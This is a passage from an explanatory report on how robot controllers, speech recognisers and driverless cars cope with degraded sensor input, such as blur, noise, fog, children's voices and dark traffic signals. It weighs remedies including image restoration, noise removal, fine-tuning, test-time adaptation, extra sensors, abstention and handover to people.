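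Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist elsewhere. For some, that meant a long journey and a day without pay, even if their eyes were healthy. Nurses were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in an image the system had rejected. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

The system still had reason to reject some images, since a false "healthy" result could let someone go blind. The problem was what happened after a rejection. The researchers later changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed rejected photographs together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The system could then be just as cautious with much less burden on patients. The study is now old, and a newer model might reject fewer images, but a photograph taken in a dim room would still contain less information.

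### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left much of the city without traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Its cars have radar and lidar as well as cameras, but these sensors could not make up for the missing red or green lights.

Waymo wrote a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the incident. Sometimes, however, a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service.

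Chow's rule for when to ask assumes a known penalty for each question, but here the penalty depended on how many other cars were asking. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 2. If an outage raises this to 30, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. The first car to ask faces little delay, but after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 20 minutes while blocking a junction that buses and fire engines may need.

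A disturbance that affects many cars at once therefore needs a plan for the whole fleet. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more readily. This is reasonable if the cars handle such junctions well. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo's figure doesn't show how many were made with human help. The company could also stop sending new trips into an area as soon as its traffic signals fail, which would reduce requests for human help without making each car less cautious.

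The harms of acting and stopping also fall on different people. FSD's failure to recognise poor visibility harmed few people in the known crashes, but one of them died. In Thailand and San Francisco, refusals and questions delayed many people. An evaluation has to count both crashes and delays, because otherwise it would favour a system that stops at every doubt or one that drives on through fog.

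On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which lack a permanently attached steering wheel and pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency is examining how Tesla certified the vehicles, not how they cope with fog. Passengers can't take over in the usual way, so a louder chime wouldn't help them if the cameras can't see. The car itself has to slow down and find somewhere to stop, early enough that it doesn't come to rest in a foggy traffic lane.

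## Experiments that test remedies

To keep a bad input from leading to a wrong action, engineers can clean the input, train the model on similar inputs, adjust the model while it runs, add another sensor, or make the system stop and ask for help. Every remedy has drawbacks, and some work only on the distortions their developers prepared for.

### Restoring a robot's camera images

*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, which measured the damage from camera and lens faults, also tests a remedy called the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT). CRT is a separate network between the camera and the robot's controller. It estimates the clean image from each damaged one, so the controller doesn't need retraining.

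To train CRT, the researchers recorded successful runs of the simulated tasks, added faults to the images and made the network reproduce the originals. Training minimised

$$L = 10\,L_{1} + L_{\text{SSIM}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{adv}} .$$

$L_1$ measures the difference between pixels, and $L_{\text{SSIM}}$ measures differences in brightness, contrast and structure. $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls when a second network classifies the restored image as real. Using $L_1$ alone tends to produce blurry images, and a robot needs sharp edges in the image to grasp an object.

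The table shows success rates without and with CRT.

| Fault | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% → 89% | 43% → 33% | 58% → 47% |
| Electronic noise | 87% → 79% | 13% → 4% | 27.6% → 34.6% |
| Water drops | 68% → 87% | 11% → 15% | 40% → 43.3% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% → 89% | 16% → 11% | 33% → 40.6% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% → 89% | 1% → 15% | 20% → 41.4% |
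| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% → 87% | 0% → 3% | 20.6% → 32.2% |

For π0.5, CRT undid almost all the damage from lines, water drops and the black square. It made electronic noise more harmful, although the paper's text lists this result among the recoveries.

With CRT on, the smaller SmolVLA lost 10 or 11 points on clean images, so leaving CRT on all the time could do more harm than good. On Meta-World, the model gained 21.4 points when lines covered 20% of the image and lost 11 on clean images. At those rates, CRT helps overall only if lines cover that much of the image more than about a third of the time. The paper suggests switching CRT on only after detecting a fault, which requires a reliable detector. CRT also takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per image.

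The black square result may not hold outside the test. CRT can't recover what is behind the square, but it trained on a successful run of every task in the test, so it may have learned what is usually there. If someone moved the cup in a real kitchen, CRT might draw it in its old place, and the robot would reach there. A speech recogniser that completes "delete" as "delete all" makes the same kind of error.

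The researchers tested CRT only on the five kinds of fault it had trained on. Its 87% success rate with heavy lines is therefore no evidence that it can handle glare or a greasy fingerprint.

### Noise removal before speech recognition

Recent experiments have found that removing noise from recordings can seriously harm speech recognition. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, took 500 recordings of mock medical consultations and added three types of noise at three levels each. They then ran four recognisers with and without MetricGAN+, a widely used noise remover.

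The recognisers made more errors after noise removal in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition. When hospital background noise was 10 decibels quieter than the speech, noise removal raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 7.3% to 12.3%. Even on the original recordings, it raised error rates by between 1.3 and 3.2 percentage points.

MetricGAN+ divides a recording into small cells, each covering a short time $n$ and a narrow range of frequencies $k$. It multiplies the strength of the sound in each cell, $|X[n,k]|$, by a factor $M[n,k]$ that a network chooses:

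$$\hat S[n,k]=M[n,k]\cdot|X[n,k]| .$$

To suppress a fan's hiss, the network assigns small factors to cells with weak, high-frequency sound. But an "s" is also a hiss, so the same factors can weaken it until "sat" is hard to distinguish from "fat". MetricGAN+ was trained to make speech sound better to people, which doesn't necessarily preserve the information a recogniser uses.

Noise removal may also create a domain shift. Whisper's developers trained it on 680,000 hours of audio, including noisy recordings, so it has learned to cope with fans and traffic, but it has probably had much less practice with speech that has gaps where a noise remover cut too much. Turgeman and Tirer's compression step reduced errors for a classifier trained on compressed data, but Whisper was not trained on the output of MetricGAN+.

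This experiment tested one noise remover, with noise added by software. The researchers work at EkaCare, a company with its own medical transcription service, and its employees acted out the consultations. However, a second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) used SAM-Audio, a newer model that extracts a chosen sound from a mixture. It brought 72% of the noisy English recordings closer to the clean originals, but the error rate of Whisper's base version rose from 10.5% to 21.7%.

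All five versions of Whisper did worse with SAM-Audio, in both English and Bengali. Two of them, including the largest, already had error rates above 110% on the original English recordings, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The results for the other three are more credible, and their error rates in English rose by 9 to 11 points.

Noise removal can also help. Islam and colleagues cite earlier work in which it lowered errors by more than 30% in relative terms on a standard test of noisy speech. *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that systems with a speech-enhancement stage have achieved top results in recognition challenges. The results probably conflict because some noise removers and recognisers work together better than others. Developers can improve the match by training the recogniser on cleaned audio or training the noise remover to reduce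 the recogniser's errors. The two experiments that found harm added a general-purpose noise remover to recognisers that nobody had adapted to it.

A cheap compromise is to mix some of the original recording back in. If $x$ is the original and $\hat s$ the cleaned version, the recogniser could receive

$$y=(1-w)\,\hat s+w\,x .$$

If the noise remover has deleted an "s" completely, a weight of $w=0.3$ restores it at 30% of its original amplitude, along with 30% of the noise. According to *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends* (2026), earlier research found that this kind of blending reduces the harm from processing artefacts. The paper proposes a small network that chooses the weight, so developers don't have to tune it.

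Many assistants may remove noise without their developers having chosen to. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that operating systems often suppress noise by default before an application receives the audio, so it's worth testing a recogniser with this setting on and off.

### Fine-tuning on children's speech

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. *How Speech Recognition Systems Struggle with Children's Voices* (Holmes, 2025) presents results from a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned the large version of Whisper v2 on children's speech. The table gives word error rates for people speaking English.

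| Speakers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American children (My Science Tutor) | 25% | 12% |
| American children reading aloud | 7% | 2% |
| British children | 74% | 3% |
| Swedish children | 30% | 7% |
| Italian children | 35% | 4% |
| German children | 78% | 31% |
| Chinese children | 29% | 14% |
| Adults | 5% | 4% |

Holmes describes the reduction as about 50% for most of the datasets, but in the table, errors fell by more than half in every group of children and by 96% for British children.

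The British result is probably misleading. Before fine-tuning, Whisper did much worse on British children than on Swedish children speaking English as a foreign language, a difference that the children's voices can't easily explain. Some peculiarity of the British recordings, or text that Whisper invented, may have inflated the 74% error rate, and fine-tuning may have fixed that problem too. The best results also came from training on several collections together, so the test recordings probably resembled the training recordings in microphone and task as well as age.

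Adults' error rate fell slightly, but this was measured on only one collection of adult speech, and fine-tuning can make a recogniser worse for its original users. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper on a mixture of typical speech and dysarthric speech, which is hard to understand because the speaker has trouble controlling the muscles used for speech. Recognition of dysarthric speech improved greatly in both collections tested, but recognition of typical speech became substantially worse in one and stayed about the same in the other.

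The same experiment helps explain the mixed results for noise removal. Speech enhancement helped before Whisper was fine-tuned on dysarthric speech, but generally gave no further improvement afterwards. Its usefulness therefore depends partly on what speech the recogniser has been trained on.

Fine-tuning can also introduce a new fault. *EchoVoices* (2025) fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper on Mandarin recordings of young children and older adults. It reports large improvements overall, but one medium-sized model began leaving out many words. The researchers corrected this by having the system look up similar training examples while it transcribed, which lowered that model's character error rate to 17.7%.

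One way to tune speech recognition for children without making it less accurate for adults is to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leave the original model unchanged. Developers can switch the adapter on for children and off for everyone else. *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition* (2026) argues that a single adapter may not suit all children, because error rates are especially high for kindergarten-aged children, and investigates whether information about age can help.

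The system then has to know who is speaking. Software that estimates age from the voice could choose wrongly, as it did with the children in the MRI recordings. A parent could choose the setting instead, but a smart speaker in a kitchen may be used by a four-year-old and a grandparent within the same minute.

### Telephone speech and varied robot training

In the British accent experiment, Haq and colleagues fine-tuned two recognisers on the bank's recordings of British-accented financial questions, with telephone-style sound and noise. For one of them, Nemotron, the average error rate across all conditions and accents fell from 18.2% to 16.1%. The gap between its best and worst accent groups narrowed from 2.3 to 1.5 points, and the share of correct requests on clean recordings rose from 75.5% to 78.2%.

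The other recogniser, Parakeet, barely changed, from 16.6% to 16.5%, although its accent gap also narrowed. The two models are the same size and have similar designs. Haq and colleagues conclude that the robustness gap comes from training data, not model design, but the Parakeet result is hard to reconcile with that, because the added data didn't help both models equally.

The training recordings, like the test, also contained financial questions, so Nemotron may have learned words such as shop names and "last quarter" as well as the sound of a telephone line. To separate these effects, the researchers could fine-tune one copy on clean financial questions and another on telephone recordings about other topics.

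Varied training data also helped robot controllers. *LIBERO-Plus* fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful simulated runs with varied scenes. The model's average success rate on disturbed tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%.

| Disturbance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Image noise, blur or fog | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
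| Robot's starting position | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |

The gain for camera viewpoint was 37.2 points, which suggests that much of the earlier weakness came from narrow training data. Even with more varied training data, the robot still failed in about 70% of trials with a changed starting position.

The paper describes these as gains on unseen variations, but the researchers made the training runs with the same automated system as the test. Training therefore included the same kinds of change, even if a particular camera angle was new. Collecting 20,000 demonstrations on a physical robot would also take 333 hours at one minute each, not counting failed attempts or the time to rearrange the table.

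### Adapting a robot during a task

Developers can't collect examples of every fault in advance. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) proposes SALT, a method that adjusts the controller after a disturbance starts. It needs no examples of the disturbance and no human to label the right movements.

SALT uses the part of a robot's plan that would otherwise be discarded. In simulation, the controller SmolVLA plans 50 movements, carries out eight and then makes a new plan from a new image. The 42 unused movements from the old plan cover the same moments as the first 42 of the new one. If the image becomes blurred while the robot is carrying a cube to a bowl, the new plan may go wrong, but the robot still has the rest of the old plan, which was made from a clear image.

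SALT adjusts a small part of the controller until it comes closer to producing the old plan from the blurred image. In simplified form, each adjustment is

$$\phi_t=\phi_{t-1}-\alpha\,\nabla L(\phi_{t-1};\,o_t,\,Y_t),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the 2,560 numbers that SALT may change in SmolVLA, $o_t$ is the current input, and $Y_t$ is the unused part of the old plan. The loss $L$ measures how badly the controller reproduces that plan, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. After five adjustments, the controller makes its plan again and the robot moves. SALT keeps the changes and repeats the process at the next plan.

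Lee and colleagues tested the method with four kinds of blur and with fog, all starting partway through the task. SmolVLA's average success rate rose from 43.9% to 53.2%, and GR00T's from 58.7% to 66.0%. Success rates with clean images stayed within 1 percentage point of their original level. When the researchers used a plan from a different run of the same task as the target, SmolVLA did no better than without adaptation, so the benefit depended on the robot's own earlier plan.

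On a physical robot, the team scored partial progress on three tasks from 0 to 1. With SALT, the average score rose from 0.49 to 0.61 across trials with digital blur, digital fog, the lights off or a mesh over the camera. But the robot still failed to finish about 80% of these trials. The published counts add up to 47 completed out of 240 with SALT, compared with 21 out of 240 without it.

SALT also needs a clear view at the start. When the disturbance was present from the first image, success stayed at about 33%, because the robot had no good plan to learn from. This limits its use for lasting faults. If grease lands on the lens during a task, SALT may help the robot finish, but it resets the controller before the next task, so someone has to clean the lens first.

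The robot also has to wait while SALT adjusts its plan. On a powerful data-centre chip, SmolVLA took about 0.56 seconds to produce an adjusted plan, instead of 0.13 seconds without the adjustment. That may be acceptable for putting a block in a drawer, but it's a long delay for catching a falling cup.

### Adding a second sensor

The same experiment is a controlled test of how much a second camera helps. SmolVLA succeeded in 71.5% of simulated trials when both cameras gave clean images, 43.9% when both images were distorted, and 54.0% when only the scene camera's image was distorted. A clear wrist camera therefore prevented the loss of about 10 of the 28 percentage points lost when both images were distorted.

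A backup sensor helps most if it isn't impaired by the same conditions as the main one. Suppose that each of two sensors misses an obstacle 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. But if both are cameras and fog hides the obstacle from them 8% of the time, the second camera can't reduce the misses below 8%. Radar could do better in fog, but a test of two cameras can't show by how much.

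Adding a sensor can also create a new way to fail, because the model may come to depend on it. In simulation, π0.5 usually failed when Suh and colleagues blacked out its scene camera, even though its wrist camera still worked. Three other models in *LIBERO-Plus* coped much better without the scene camera, so models vary greatly in how well they use the remaining sensor.

A fair test of radar in cars would run the software on the same drives in fog, rain and glare, with the camera alone, with both sensors, and with each sensor broken in turn. The broken sensor should sometimes send plausible but outdated data, since a frozen image impaired robots' performance more than a black one.

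### Thresholds, questions and handovers

When a system can't repair its input, it can decline to act on it, but the user still needs something done. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests and would get 900 right. If it sets aside the 150 it is least confident about, 70 of which it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the remaining 850 is 96.5%, up from 90%.

| What happens to the 150 uncertain requests | Done correctly | Done wrongly | Not done |
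|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant guesses | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| It refuses | 820 | 30 | 150 |
| It asks, and 80% of the questions resolve the problem | 940 | 30 | 30 |
| It hands over to a person, who resolves 96% | 964 | 30 | 6 |

Reporting only the 96.5% accuracy would leave out the 150 people who got no help. Most of them get help if the assistant asks a question or hands them over to staff, but this adds 150 questions or takes up staff time. None of these responses prevents the 30 confident mistakes. To prevent those, the assistant would need a better estimate of its own reliability.

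The bank assistant tested by Haq and colleagues shows that abstention can catch only a small share of failures. On clean recordings, the assistant failed on 21.9% of requests. It abstained in 16.2% of those failures, or about 3.5% of all requests. In the other failures, the customer got a wrong result instead of a prompt to try again. When the assistant did not abstain, it was right about 81% of the time.

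Spoken clarifying questions invite short answers, which speech recognisers often get wrong. An assistant that asks "Which shop?" may mishear the reply too. Offering two choices makes the answer easier to recognise. Alexa rarely asked clarifying questions of the older adults who used it at home, but the questions still helped when it did.

Passing uncertain cases to people works well when there's no hurry. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) tests software that accepts Dutch transcripts it classifies as correct and leaves the rest for people to transcribe. After the researchers fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on about eight hours of children's speech, the share of accepted transcripts that were right rose from 94.6% to 99.3%. This figure has to be read together with the share left for people, because software that accepted only one transcript would score 100% if that transcript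 were correct.

Robots have less time, and they first need to detect the problem. SALT includes a detector that compares each image with the previous one and starts the adjustments after an unusually large change. It went off in 26.5% of SmolVLA's undisturbed trials and 12.5% of GR00T's. It also failed to go off in 246 of 1,000 disturbed trials with GR00T, mostly those with motion blur or fog. A false alarm in SALT only uses some computing time. If the detector were used to call a person, it would do so unnecessarily in about a quarter of SmolVLA's normal tasks.

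This detector would probably also miss a frozen camera, because it reacts only to large differences between images and two identical images differ by zero. Lee and colleagues describe it as a way to save computation, not as a precise detector of disturbances, so a robot would need a separate check for images that stop changing while its arm is moving.

A handover prevents harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{person}}+t_{\text{stop}}<t_{\text{harm}},$$

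where the terms on the left are the times needed to detect the fault, for a person to react, and to stop the machine. The physical robot in the SALT experiment carries out 25 movements at 30 per second before it plans again, so a fault could go undetected for 0.83 seconds. If the arm moves at 20 centimetres per second and a person takes 2 seconds to react, it travels about 57 centimetres before anyone intervenes. By then it may have knocked over the cup or hit someone's hand.

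Drivers in the FSD crashes faced the same problem at much higher speed because the warnings came late. A more accurate detector would not have helped them if it had still warned them just before impact. A robot arm can avoid the problem by stopping before it calls a person. It may also be able to recover alone, as Zhang and colleagues found when they disturbed robots' movements and let the robots return to an earlier position to try again.

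### Which remedies carry over to new distortions

Fine-tuning helps mostly under the conditions it covers. The Dutch model in *Transcribing Children's Speech* improved greatly on recordings like those it was trained on, but on a second, noisy collection of children's speech its error rate fell only from 77.6% to 70.4%. The second collection consisted mostly of single words and the first mostly of sentences, so noise wasn't the only difference. The bank's fine-tuned recognisers likewise closed more of the gap on telephone audio, the condition they were trained on. Broader training, as in *LIBERO-Plus*, should help with more conditions, but the test in that paper doesn't include an entirely new kind of disturbance.

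Of these remedies, there is least reason to expect image restoration to generalise, because CRT made results worse even on one of the faults it was trained on. General-purpose noise removal can make recognition worse under nearly any condition if the recogniser wasn't trained on its output.

The evidence for SALT is better. It was not trained on any of the distortions in its tests, and it used the same settings for all of them. It also helped when someone covered the physical robot's camera with a mesh. It did not help when the lights were switched off during a block-stacking task, which left the robot with almost no useful information, and it can't help with a fault that was present from the start.

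A second sensor can help with a disturbance nobody anticipated if the disturbance doesn't affect that sensor and the model can use it alone. Asking a person can also work for almost any distortion, since the answer brings new information. Both asking and stopping depend on detecting the problem, and a detector can be as specific to certain distortions as any other trained component. With GR00T, SALT's detector caught more than 90% of Gaussian blur cases but only 31.5% of motion blur cases.

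Developers can check whether a remedy works on new kinds of distortion by leaving one kind out of both training and the detector's calibration, then testing on it. They might train a kitchen robot on noise, fog and water drops, then test it on grease. If its success rate improves only on the first three, the robot still needs a safe way to stop when its lens gets greasy.
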